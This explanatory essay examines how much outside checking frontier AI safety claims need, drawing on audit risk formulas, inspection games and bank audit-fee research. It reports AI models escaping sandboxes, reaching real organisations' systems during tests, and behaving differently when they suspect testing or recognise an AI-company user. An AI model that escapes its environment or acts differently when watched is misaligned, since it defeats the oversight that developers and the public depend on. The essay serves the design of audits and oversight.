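# How much outside assessment frontier AI safety claims need, and what sets the depth of an audit

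## Developers' safety claims and what outside assessors do with them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish claims about how safe those models are, and outsiders such as government institutes, nonprofit research groups and consulting firms increasingly check these claims. Financial auditors do comparable work on company accounts, under settled rules about how much they must examine before signing off. AI has no such rules yet, so assessors have to decide how much checking each claim needs.

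Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives no serious help to anyone building a biological weapon. An outsider assessing this claim could read the developer's written argument and judge whether it is coherent. Rerunning the developer's tests or designing new ones would take longer. A trial comparing how far biologists get with and without the model could take months and still leave some doubt.

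Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed one of Anthropic's judgements about these thresholds, points out that the company already treats several of its models as past the lower one. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its model Claude Fable 5.1 fell short of the higher one. An outsider checking that claim has to decide how the model compares with some of the best scientists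 in the world, which is much harder than deciding whether it will answer a dangerous question.

### Frontier developers and their risk reports

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a general-purpose model as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model from scratch, or that significantly extends one through further training or major additions such as the use of tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are frontier developers, but a bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model is not. Brundage and colleagues preferred this definition to one based on computing power or spending because capability bears more directly on risk. Under this definition, an unchanged model stops counting as frontier AI once it falls more than a year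 behind the best.

For some years, developers have published "system cards", which give test results for each new model. In a risk report, the developer also argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats the company considered, the evidence on what its models can do and tend to do, the protections in place and the remaining risk, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. The company's own experts write the draft, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it.

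Developers' safety arguments can be long. In Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, the chapter on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, two of which are subdivided. One claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. The chapter then lists four limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. To accept the conclusion, an outsider has to accept each claim or show that the conclusion holds without it.

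Readers of the public version can do only part of this, because Anthropic redacts some material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The public also cannot rely on the company's own check alone. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers cannot foresee all the risks of their systems, and that they judge those risks under pressure to release on time.

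### Evaluation, review and audit

An evaluation tests a model, typically by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing the responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some evaluations measure what the model can do and others test for bad behaviour. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any measurement or analysis of models and of the organisations that run them, but the narrower sense is more useful for telling the three activities apart.

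A reviewer judges a written argument and can do so without testing the model. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who belong to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. This finding concerned Anthropic's argument, and the risk itself may well have been very low. A reviewer may also approve a well-reasoned argument that relies on incorrect test results.

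An audit checks claims against a standard and ends in a stated conclusion. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can rely on them. An audit may include evaluations and reviews, but it also needs a standard. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that no standard yet settles what a rigorous audit of frontier AI involves. By this measure, much of what people call AI auditing is still evaluation or review.

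### Five kinds of safety claim

How much work it takes to assess a safety claim depends first on the kind of claim. There are five kinds, and the evidence that would confirm them differs greatly.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Test claim: the developer ran a test as described | The model answered 60% of a set of virology questions correctly | A rerun with the same model version, prompts and scoring rules |
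| Capability claim: the model lacks a dangerous ability | The model cannot replace a specialist in developing a new pathogen | Determined attempts to bring out the ability, all falling short of a limit set beforehand |
| Safeguard claim: a protection works | A filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons | Failed attacks by skilled outsiders, and records showing that the filter ran on all traffic |
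| Tendency claim: the model has no harmful tendency | The model does not break out of the environment in which it works | Good behaviour in realistic settings where the model sees no sign of a test, and evidence from its internal workings |
| Policy claim: the company follows its own policy | The required officers approved the risk report before publication | Internal records and interviews with staff |

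Claims about test results are the easiest to settle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of frontier developers, describes how assessors rerun a developer's tests, usually choosing results that are surprising or close to a threshold. They need a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts. Reruns can expose programming errors, biased scoring, or results that change when someone rewords a prompt slightly. Some variation is unavoidable, because a model does not always give the same answer twice. Assessors can overcome most of the other obstacles with enough time, money and access. But confirming a test result establishes rather little, because a faithful rerun repeats any flaws in the test's design. In the Forum's example, a quiz on pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology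 rather than the ability to make a weapon.

Policy claims are also fairly easy to check, and checking them most resembles what financial auditors already do. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside check, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. Documents alone may not be enough for this. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the responsible officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The yearly check, which the policy explicitly limits to procedure, can confirm that they made this decision but not whether it was right.

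A developer who claims that a safeguard works is claiming both that it stops people who try to get around it and that it is switched on. A single successful attack can badly damage the first claim, while a failed one shows only that these attackers did not get through in the time they had. The second claim can also be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on traffic through the platforms it used to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. An assessor could have attacked the public product for all eleven months without finding the gap, because it was elsewhere in the company's systems.

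Capability claims are hard to assess because the assessor has to show that an ability is absent. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the tester did a poor job of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Better tools, further training or a more skilled user might have raised the score. The assessor also needs to know how high a score would be too high. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had expert teams use the model in demanding biology exercises. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, though no team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold for new weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but objected that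 nobody knew what kind of higher number would have crossed it. The objection seems right, and it matters especially for outsiders, who could confirm every figure and still have no agreed way to confirm the conclusion. After the previous Mythos release, MCNAIR had urged Anthropic to work with third parties on new tests and independent risk assessments.

Claims about a model's tendencies are the hardest to verify. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic put the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier model. The fall is good evidence of improvement, but it does not show what rate to expect in ordinary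 use, because most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Even a perfect score would have left some doubt, because when a model fails in none of *n* independent trials, the tester can exclude, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*. For 1,800 trials that is about one in 600, and it holds only for situations like those in the test.

The more serious difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. In a related study, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, according to Krywko, but models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI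 company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

Tests of tendencies still have some value. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. But Mallen also stressed how hard it is to learn much about behaviour outside the settings tested. More hours of the same testing would do little to solve that problem, so an assessor would need different evidence, such as records of the model at work inside the company or studies of its internal workings, and both depend on access.

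### Kinds of access and degrees of assurance

Testers describe access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access they can send the model queries and read its answers, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds a view of some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets them inspect and modify the whole model, including its weights, which are the numbers set by training. Black-box access is enough to break a safeguard. Being able to train the model further helps a lot in testing a capability claim, and someone testing a tendency claim may want to look for signs of deception that do not appear in the answers. These terms cover only access to the model, and an assessor needs access to the company to check a policy claim or find out whether a filter was running.

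Assurance is the confidence that an audit gives its readers, and accountants distinguish two degrees of it. For limited assurance, the accountant mostly asks questions and looks for figures that do not fit, then reports that nothing came to light to suggest the statement is wrong. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the accountant gathers much more evidence, tests records directly, and gives a positive opinion that the statement is correct in all important respects. Listed companies' annual accounts normally receive reasonable assurance, while half-year accounts often receive only limited assurance. For the biological-weapons claim, an assessor giving limited assurance would read the file, question the staff and report finding nothing against the claim. An assessor giving reasonable assurance would have to say that the claim is correct, which seems difficult to justify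 from the developer's documents alone. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade AI audits in a similar way.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later reported a fourth case, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did have access. The incidents therefore counted against claims about how the models tend to behave and claims about how the companies ran their tests. In its August risk report,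 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents as a reason.

The companies responded by promising to give outsiders access. Anthropic began to give METR's staff access much like that of its own employees. On September 29 the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Eastland (2026) noted in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal weight. It was still a change of course for an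 administration whose officials had distrusted the groups best suited to outside assessment.

In December the six companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" could also cover two quite different jobs. A company could keep its promise by paying for a few days of model testing, or by giving access to its records and staff to someone who will sign an opinion.

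## What audit theory says sets the amount of checking

Financial auditors have a standard method for setting the amount of checking. They decide how much risk they will accept of approving accounts that are wrong, then work out how much checking keeps the risk that low. Some economists instead ask at what point further checking costs more than it is worth, and others ask how much checking would make lying unprofitable. These approaches can give very different answers when errors are rare or the auditor's methods are weak, as they are for many claims about AI models.

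### The audit risk model

A regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets the standards for auditors of companies listed in the United States. In the PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on accounts that contain a material error, meaning one large enough to change the decisions of people who rely on them. For this to happen, an error has to arise, the company's own controls have to miss it, and the auditor has to miss it as well. Auditors call the chances of these events inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. Multiplying them gives the audit risk model:

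audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The auditor can only estimate inherent risk and control risk, but can lower detection risk by doing more work. For planning, auditors therefore turn the formula around:

detection risk = audit risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk)

Suppose a developer claims that its model tries to escape its sandbox in fewer than 1% of tasks. An outside assessor accepts a 5% risk that this claim is false and gets approved anyway. The assessor thinks such a claim has an 80% chance of being false before anyone checks it, and that the developer's own testing would miss half of the false ones, so control risk is 0.5. Detection risk can then be as high as 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5%. If the assessor gives the developer's testing no credit, control risk is 1.0 and the maximum detection risk falls to 6.25%.

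These inputs are invented, and a real assessor would have trouble finding much better ones. Outsiders have only recently begun to check AI safety claims, so there is little record of how often such claims turn out to be false. Even the 5% has a weak basis. Leslie (1984) remarked in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk* that the figure seemed to have become a standard among American auditors, although the guidance it came from probably meant it as an illustration.

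Inherent risk also depends on which claim the auditor is checking. Leslie compared a financial firm that holds billions of dollars in securities with a manufacturer of two-ton concrete supports for expressways. An auditor would worry about whether the securities exist, because they would soon be stolen without guards and a vault, but anyone can look up their price. The supports are unlikely to be stolen, but the auditor would worry about whether they are valued correctly, because their cost depended on German steel, exchange rates, freight and duty. An AI assessor could likewise assign a low inherent risk to a developer's claim that it ran a test as described, and a high one to its claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

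Auditors can also divide detection risk between different kinds of work. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, separates the risk that detailed tests miss an error from the risk that broader checks, such as comparing figures with the auditor's expectations, miss it. If the assessor in the example also read the developer's incident records, and these would expose a false claim half the time, the assessor could accept a 25% risk that the detailed tests miss it, instead of 12.5%. The PCAOB presents multiplying these risks as a planning aid that leaves out some relevant factors, and its main standard on audit risk describes audit risk only as a "function" of the other risks.

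### From detection risk to a number of tests

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of tasks, one randomly chosen test has a 1 − *p* chance of showing no failure. The chance that *n* independent tests all show none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The assessor needs this to be no higher than the permitted detection risk. Taking logarithms gives the number of tests, provided that the assessor sees no failures:

*n* = ln(detection risk) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

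| What the assessor assumes | Permitted detection risk | Clean tests needed to catch a 1% failure rate | Clean tests needed to catch a 0.1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk 0.8, control risk 0.5 | 12.5% | 207 | 2,079 |
| Inherent risk 0.8, control risk 1.0 | 6.25% | 276 | 2,772 |
| Inherent risk 1.0, control risk 1.0 | 5% | 299 | 2,995 |

Auditors of company accounts use the same arithmetic. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor examines 60 items for breaches of a company procedure and finds none. The auditor may then conclude that the breach rate is probably below 5%, since a 5% rate would produce 60 clean items less than one time in twenty. The size of the population hardly matters unless the population is very small, so a developer with a billion user conversations on file would need no larger a random sample than one with a million.

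An assessor who stops relying on the developer's testing needs only a third more tests, 276 instead of 207, but catching a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many. For small *p* the formula is close to ln(1 ÷ detection risk) ÷ *p*, so the number of tests grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure and only with the logarithm of the assessor's strictness. The assessor would have to lower detection risk from 12.5% to about one in a billion to multiply the tests by ten through strictness alone. Lowering the accepted audit risk from 5% to 0.5% would add only 230 tests.

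This is a problem for AI safety claims, because some of the failures that matter most would be very rare. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million at a detection risk of 12.5%, an assessor would need about two million tests without a failure. A model that handles 100 million tasks a day would fail about 100 times a day at that rate.

The formula also leaves out the risk that an honest developer fails the test by bad luck. Woodhead (1997), in *The other audit risk*, pointed out that the multiplicative model covers the risk of wrongly accepting a figure but not the risk of wrongly rejecting one. An AI model that fails in 0.1% of tasks easily meets a claim that it fails in less than 1%, yet it has a 19% chance of failing at least once in 207 tests. To protect the developer, the assessor can decide beforehand to allow one failure. The same detection risk then requires 360 tests, and the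 chance of wrongly rejecting this model drops to about 5%.

### What a clean result proves

The 5% in the audit risk model is easy to misread. It is the chance, before the audit begins, that the claim is false and everyone misses it. Someone reading a clean report wants to know how likely the claim is to be false now that nobody has found anything wrong. Leslie argued that auditors should use this second figure:

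risk after a clean audit = audit risk ÷ (audit risk + 1 − inherent risk)

With the numbers used above, this is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.2), or 20%. Out of 100 such claims, 80 are false. The developer's testing exposes 40 of these and the assessor exposes another 35. That leaves 25 claims in which nobody has found an error, and 5 of them are false. To reduce that 20% to 5%, the assessor would have to lower detection risk to 2.6%, which takes 362 tests instead of 207.

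The risk that remains after a clean audit depends on whether the company's controls prevent errors or find them afterwards, a distinction Leslie drew. If the developer's precautions prevent half of the false claims, 40 in 100 claims are false when the audit starts. The assessor exposes 35 of these, leaving 5 false claims among 60 true ones, so the risk after a clean audit is about 8%. An assessor who recorded only a control risk of 0.5 would miss the difference between the two kinds of control.

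*Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992) described the two formulas as rival traditions, the multiplicative one used in the United States and Britain and the one Leslie favoured used in Canada. The Canadian formula seems clearly better for judging a finished audit. Under it, distrust of the claim adds more tests than under the multiplicative formula, but looking for rarer failures still adds more than distrust does. An assessor who is 99% sure, after considering the developer's controls, that the claim is false would need 751 clean tests to reduce the risk to 5%. In the original example, looking for a failure rate of 0.1% instead of 1% raises the number from 362 to 3,636.

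Leslie also found a weakness in the formula, which assumes that there is either no error or an error exactly at the threshold, while real errors come in every size. When Leslie put half of the starting probability just below the threshold and half just above it, a clean sample left the risk at almost 50%, because a sample of around a hundred items cannot separate two nearly identical error rates. It is therefore much easier to confirm that a model is safe if it stays far below a safety threshold than if it barely passes.

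### What further checking is worth to the auditor

The audit risk model takes the acceptable risk as given. The PCAOB justifies accepting some risk by weighing the cost of examining everything against the harm that a wrong conclusion could do. Dan Simunic's *The Pricing of Audit Services* (1980) models a similar trade-off to explain how auditors set their fees. The auditor pays for the work and expects some later losses, for instance from investors suing over an error the audit missed. More work reduces the expected loss, so the auditor keeps adding work until the next unit costs as much as the expected loss it avoids. In a competitive market, the fee covers both the work and the remaining expected loss.

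In the sandbox example, suppose that each test costs $1,000, that approving a false claim would cost the assessor $2 million, and that there is a 40% chance that the claim is false and the developer has missed it. If the failure rate to be caught is 1%, the first test lowers the assessor's expected loss by 0.4 × 0.01 × $2 million, or $8,000. Later tests are worth less, because earlier ones would probably have exposed a false claim already. The assessor stops after 207 tests. The audit risk model gives the same number, because these costs happen to justify accepting a 5% risk. The tests cost $207,000, and the assessor still faces an expected loss of about $100,000. The fee would therefore be roughly $307,000, with about a third of it covering that expected loss.

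Now suppose the failure rate to be caught is 0.1%. The first test lowers the expected loss by only $800, which is less than the test costs, so the assessor does no testing and either refuses the job or asks for about $800,000 for bearing the risk. Under the audit risk model, the same situation required 2,079 tests. A claim that is harder to verify therefore gets more work if a rule fixes the acceptable risk, but may get less if the auditor decides how much to do. A high audit fee is also not proof of extra work, which makes effort harder to infer from fees.

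The auditor in Simunic's model counts only its own losses. If approving the false claim would do $2 billion of harm, mostly to other people, the public would want 895 tests at the 1% failure rate. An assessor who can lose only $2 million would still stop at 207. Real auditors may stop even sooner. *Uncertain Litigation Cost and Seller Behavior*, a study that used an auditing game, suggests that people cope badly with losses that occur only in some years. Auditors may therefore give too little weight to possible lawsuits and too much to the immediate cost of the work. This seems a good reason to set the depth of an AI audit by rule or contract, especially when the assessor has little to lose from a mistake.

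### Checking as a deterrent

Both models assume that the false claim already exists, so they leave out that a developer may consider the chance of getting caught before making one. Researchers study this problem with inspection games, which grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing in which the inspected party can manipulate the data, and includes auditing among the applications.

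Let a developer gain *g* from a false claim that nobody exposes and lose *F* if someone does. An assessor carries out an audit with probability *a*, and the audit exposes a false claim with probability *d*. The developer gets caught with probability *a* × *d*, so the false claim brings in (1 − *ad*)*g* − *adF* on average. If honesty brings in zero, lying does not pay as long as

*a* × *d* ≥ *g* ÷ (*g* + *F*)

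Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derived an equivalent condition for states that have signed an arms-control treaty. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, the chance of getting caught has to be at least 25% to deter cheating. An audit that exposes half of all false claims then has to take place half the time. If it exposes only a fifth of them, even constant auditing gives a 20% chance, which is too low. A thorough audit every other year would therefore work better than a superficial one every year. Alternatively, raising the penalty *F* from 30 to 40 would make constant superficial auditing just sufficient.

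The condition also assumes that the inspector keeps inspecting. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on public transport, passengers have no reason to dodge the fare if the chance of a check is at least the fare divided by the fine. But once everybody pays, the inspectors cost money and catch nobody, so the operator is tempted to withdraw them. In the resulting balance, some passengers always dodge the fare. Munich's treasurer raised this problem of cost in 1997, complaining that fines covered only about half of what the city's ticket inspectors cost. False alarms cause a similar problem in arms control, because they make inspection costly even when the inspected state is honest. Avenhaus showed that an inspector can restore honest behaviour by credibly announcing the inspection strategy in advance. For AI, this favours fixing the frequency and depth of audits beforehand, so that a run of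 clean reports does not become a reason to cut them.

Auditors can also save effort by checking only some claims. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a firm whose owner alone knows how well a project has done, unless someone pays for an audit. The owner would like to report a bad result and pay the investors less. Under the best contract with fixed rules, the firm pays a fixed sum after good results and is audited only when it reports bad ones. This is much like an ordinary loan, with bankruptcy serving as the audit. Applied to AI, this means checking the claims that benefit the developer. When Anthropic says that a model has crossed its lower threshold for biological weapons and needs extra safeguards, it has little to gain from being wrong. Its claim that a model falls short of the higher threshold deserves much more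 scrutiny.

Townsend then showed that auditing at random can be better still. Suppose a firm earns either 40 or 100, and owes its investors 40 after a bad year and 70 after a good one. If it lies about a good year, it keeps 60 instead of 30. If the investors audit half of all reports of a bad year and take everything when they expose a lie, a lying firm keeps 30 on average, the same as an honest one, and the investors pay for half as many audits. Townsend's owners dislike risk, so an even lower rate would be enough to deter them. But Townsend assumed that an audit always reveals the truth, which corresponds to *d* = 1. If audits are weak, random checking can make the chance of getting caught too low to deter lying.

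Another reason to check some accounts at random is that managers can put their misstatements in accounts that look safe if auditors concentrate on those that look riskiest. In the experiment in *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, participants acting as auditors did not naturally anticipate this. An AI developer that knows which claims outsiders will test could be tempted to misstate the others, so an assessor should sometimes test a claim that looks safe.

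### When the assumptions fail

Multiplying the risks is valid if each one takes the earlier ones into account. Control risk must be the chance that the company misses an error that has arisen, and detection risk the chance that the auditor misses an error that the company has already missed. An auditor who estimates the risks separately can go wrong, because the same cause can raise several at once. A research summary in the Journal of Accountancy gives the example of aggressive management, which can make errors more likely and also weaken the controls that should catch them.

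The effect can be large. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, with an inherent risk of 0.6 and a control risk of 0.2, while the other half are careless, with risks of 1.0 and 0.8. The averages are 0.8 and 0.5, as in the sandbox example. But at a detection risk of 12.5%, the audit risk is 1.5% for a careful developer and 10% for a careless one, twice the target. Using averages therefore leads to too little checking of careless developers, who need it most. Auditors seem to be aware that the two risks are related. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, asked 124 senior auditors and managers to assess eight cases, and found that those who rated inherent risk higher also tended to rate control risk higher, though this does not prove that they adjusted by the right amount.

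An outside assessor of AI can also make its check depend on the developer's by borrowing the developer's test questions, tools or scoring software. A flaw in these that misled the developer will probably mislead the assessor too. In the extreme case, the outside check repeats the internal one and does not lower the risk.

The sample formula also works only if the tests are independent. Suppose an assessor writes 20 scenarios and rewords each about ten times to reach 207 tests. If the model behaves the same way in every version of a scenario, the assessor has in effect run only 20 tests. A model that fails in 1% of scenarios would pass all 20 about 82% of the time, so the detection risk is 82% instead of 12.5%. Writing new scenarios takes much more effort than rewording old ones, so the number of tests is a poor measure of an audit's depth.

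The tests must also come from the right population. The PCAOB tells auditors to give every item a chance of selection, and warns that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones. Tests of AI models rarely meet this condition, because assessors usually write the tasks themselves instead of drawing them at random from real use. For some claims, even a random sample would be unsuitable. Auditors individually examine any item that could contain a material error by itself. Similarly, an assessor who checked a complete list of Anthropic's platforms could have found the ones without biological-weapons filters.

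The most important assumption is that more work always lowers detection risk. The PCAOB recognises that an auditor can apply a procedure to every item and still miss an error, because the procedure was wrong for the purpose or the auditor failed to recognise what it turned up. Its planning formula treats this risk as negligible in a well-run audit. That assumption is harder to accept when someone is hiding the error. An older PCAOB fraud standard, *AU Section 316A*, acknowledged that even a properly performed audit may miss fraud, which often involves collusion or false documents. Knowing about the danger may not help much, because auditors assess fraud risk accurately but generally fail to adjust their procedures to match, according to earlier research cited in *Integration of Fraud Risk in the Risk of Material Misstatement* (2018).

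A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. Let *u* be the chance that the assessor's method could not reveal a false claim however often the assessor repeated it. Then

detection risk = *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

and detection risk can never fall below *u*. With *u* at 10%, reaching a detection risk of 12.5% for a 1% failure rate takes 357 tests instead of 207. Reaching 6.25% is impossible.

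Evaluation awareness can create this kind of blind spot, because repeating tests that a model recognises lowers only the second part of the formula. Blind spots also weaken deterrence, because *d* cannot be higher than 1 − *u*. If a method would miss four out of five deceptive claims however often the assessor applied it, *d* is at most 0.2. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 30, even constant auditing would then fail to deter the developer, so the assessor would need a different method or the penalty would have to be larger.

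## Audit fees when assets have no market price

Theory does not settle whether auditors work harder on claims that are harder to verify, but banks are a good place to check. Accounting rules require banks to sort many of their assets by how hard the values are to verify, and listed banks publish what they pay their auditors. Several research groups have used these figures to test whether banks with more hard-to-verify assets pay more for their audits.

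### Three levels of fair value

The fair value of an asset is the price its owner would receive in an orderly sale on the date of the accounts. The body that sets American accounting standards adopted this definition in 2006 and ranked the information companies may use to estimate fair value into three levels. International standards use the same levels. *Are Extensive Audits “Good News”?* (Mohrmann, Riepe and Stefani, 2013) describes them in detail.

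A share listed on a stock exchange belongs to Level 1 because the identical asset has a quoted price in an active market. The auditor can look the price up.

An interest-rate swap usually belongs to Level 2. In this contract, one party pays a fixed rate of interest and the other pays a rate that moves with the market. Nobody quotes a price for the exact contract, but the bank can calculate its value from market interest rates. The auditor can obtain the same rates but also has to check the calculation.

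A loan to a private company is a Level 3 asset if the bank carries it at fair value and has to rely on its own assumptions to estimate that value. Suppose the borrower owes a single payment of $10 million in five years. The bank has to choose a yearly discount rate that reflects the chance of default, among other things. At 8% the loan is worth $6.8 million, and at 10% it is worth $6.2 million. The auditor can check the arithmetic but has no market price to check the discount rate against.

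A small change in an assumption can materially change an asset's estimated value. In 2008 Wells Fargo reported that a rise of two percentage points in interest rates would reduce the value of its mortgage-backed securities by $8.8 billion. According to research that Mohrmann and colleagues cite, a rise of less than 0.04 percentage points would have changed the value materially.

Level 3 assets are a small part of most banks' balance sheets. They averaged 2.3% of total assets in Mohrmann and colleagues' sample of American banks, compared with 19.4% for Level 2 and 0.7% for Level 1. The banks recorded most of the rest at historical cost, which is roughly what they paid or lent.

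### What American banks paid

The main evidence that auditors respond to difficulty comes from Ettredge, Xu and Yi (2014), in *Fair Value Measurements and Audit Fees*. They studied listed American bank holding companies from 2008 to 2011. Companies that measured a larger share of their assets at fair value paid higher audit fees, and the link was stronger for Level 3 assets than for Level 1 or Level 2 assets. Ettredge and colleagues concluded that this pattern fits auditors doing more work when values are harder to verify.

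Mohrmann and colleagues asked the same question about American banks in the same four years, using 1,155 annual audits of 385 banks. Their results provide a check on the finding and a way to express it in money. They estimated this equation:

ln(audit fee) = *a* + *b*₁ × Level 1 share + *b*₂ × Level 2 share + *b*₃ × Level 3 share + controls

Each share is a fraction of the bank's total assets. The controls include the bank's size, types of loans, bad loans, exposure to interest rates, recent losses and capital, and whether one of the four largest audit firms (the Big 4) did the audit. The full equation explains 89% of the variation in the logarithm of fees. Fees were about 52% higher for a bank with twice the assets, and about 40% higher for a Big 4 auditor than for a smaller firm.

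The coefficient for Level 3 is 1.41, so a bank with 1% of its assets in Level 3 instead of at historical cost would pay an audit fee about 1.4% higher. The median fee in the sample was about $279,000, so the difference for a typical bank is about $4,000.

| Level | Coefficient | Extra fee for 1% of assets, at the median fee | 95% confidence interval for the extra fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.962 | $2,700 | −$2,800 to $8,300 |
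| Level 2 | 0.567 | $1,600 | −$200 to $3,400 |
| Level 3 | 1.410 | $4,000 | $100 to $7,800 |

The median bank had 1.4% of its assets in Level 3, which would account for about $5,500 of its audit fee. If it had 12.8%, as the banks with the largest Level 3 holdings did, its fee would be about $49,000, or 17%, higher. If auditors spread their fees evenly over a balance sheet, 1% of assets would account for 1% of the fee. Putting that 1% in Level 3 adds another 1.4% to the fee, so by this rough estimate a Level 3 asset costs two to three times as much to audit as an ordinary one.

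However, the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. Only the estimate for Level 3 is clearly above zero, and it stayed between 1.24 and 1.44 in five other versions of the equation. But the differences between the three levels could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.447), so Mohrmann and colleagues could not confirm that fees rise from one level to the next. The estimate for Level 1 is especially uncertain because many of the banks had hardly any Level 1 assets. In both American studies, banks pay extra for Level 3 assets, but only Ettredge and colleagues found that they pay more for these than for other fair-valued assets.

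Auditors may also shift their attention from bad loans to Level 3 values when a bank has many Level 3 assets. Mohrmann and colleagues suggested this after finding that the link between bad loans and fees weakened, and was no longer statistically significant, when they added the three shares to their equation. Another possibility is that banks with many bad loans also tended to have more Level 3 assets, which would make the two effects hard to tell apart.

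Ettredge and colleagues also compared auditors who specialised in banks with other auditors. The specialists charged less on average, perhaps because they worked more efficiently, but more for auditing fair-valued assets. According to Mohrmann and colleagues, an earlier draft of the study found that specialists charged a smaller premium for uncertain values, so the fair-value result may depend on how the researchers set up the comparison.

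### European banks and property companies

*The Impact of Fair Value Measurement on Audit Fees* (Alexeyeva and Mejia-Likosova, 2016) studied 177 listed banks in 24 European countries from 2008 to 2013. Banks with more high-uncertainty assets paid higher fees, but the total share of assets at fair value made no difference. The paper attributes this to Level 1 assets making up a large proportion of the total. In the American sample, Level 2 assets made up most of the total, so the same measure covered a mix of assets that was harder to value.

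Goncharov, Riedl and Sellhorn (2014) found that European property companies with an above-average share of fair-valued assets paid less for their audits, according to Alexeyeva and Mejia-Likosova. Goncharov and colleagues attributed this to lower effort and risk. A likely reason is that historical cost also takes work to audit. If a company records a building at cost, the auditor has to check how much depreciation to deduct and whether the building has lost value for some other reason. But Goncharov and colleagues also found that fees rose as companies moved from Level 1 to Levels 2 and 3.

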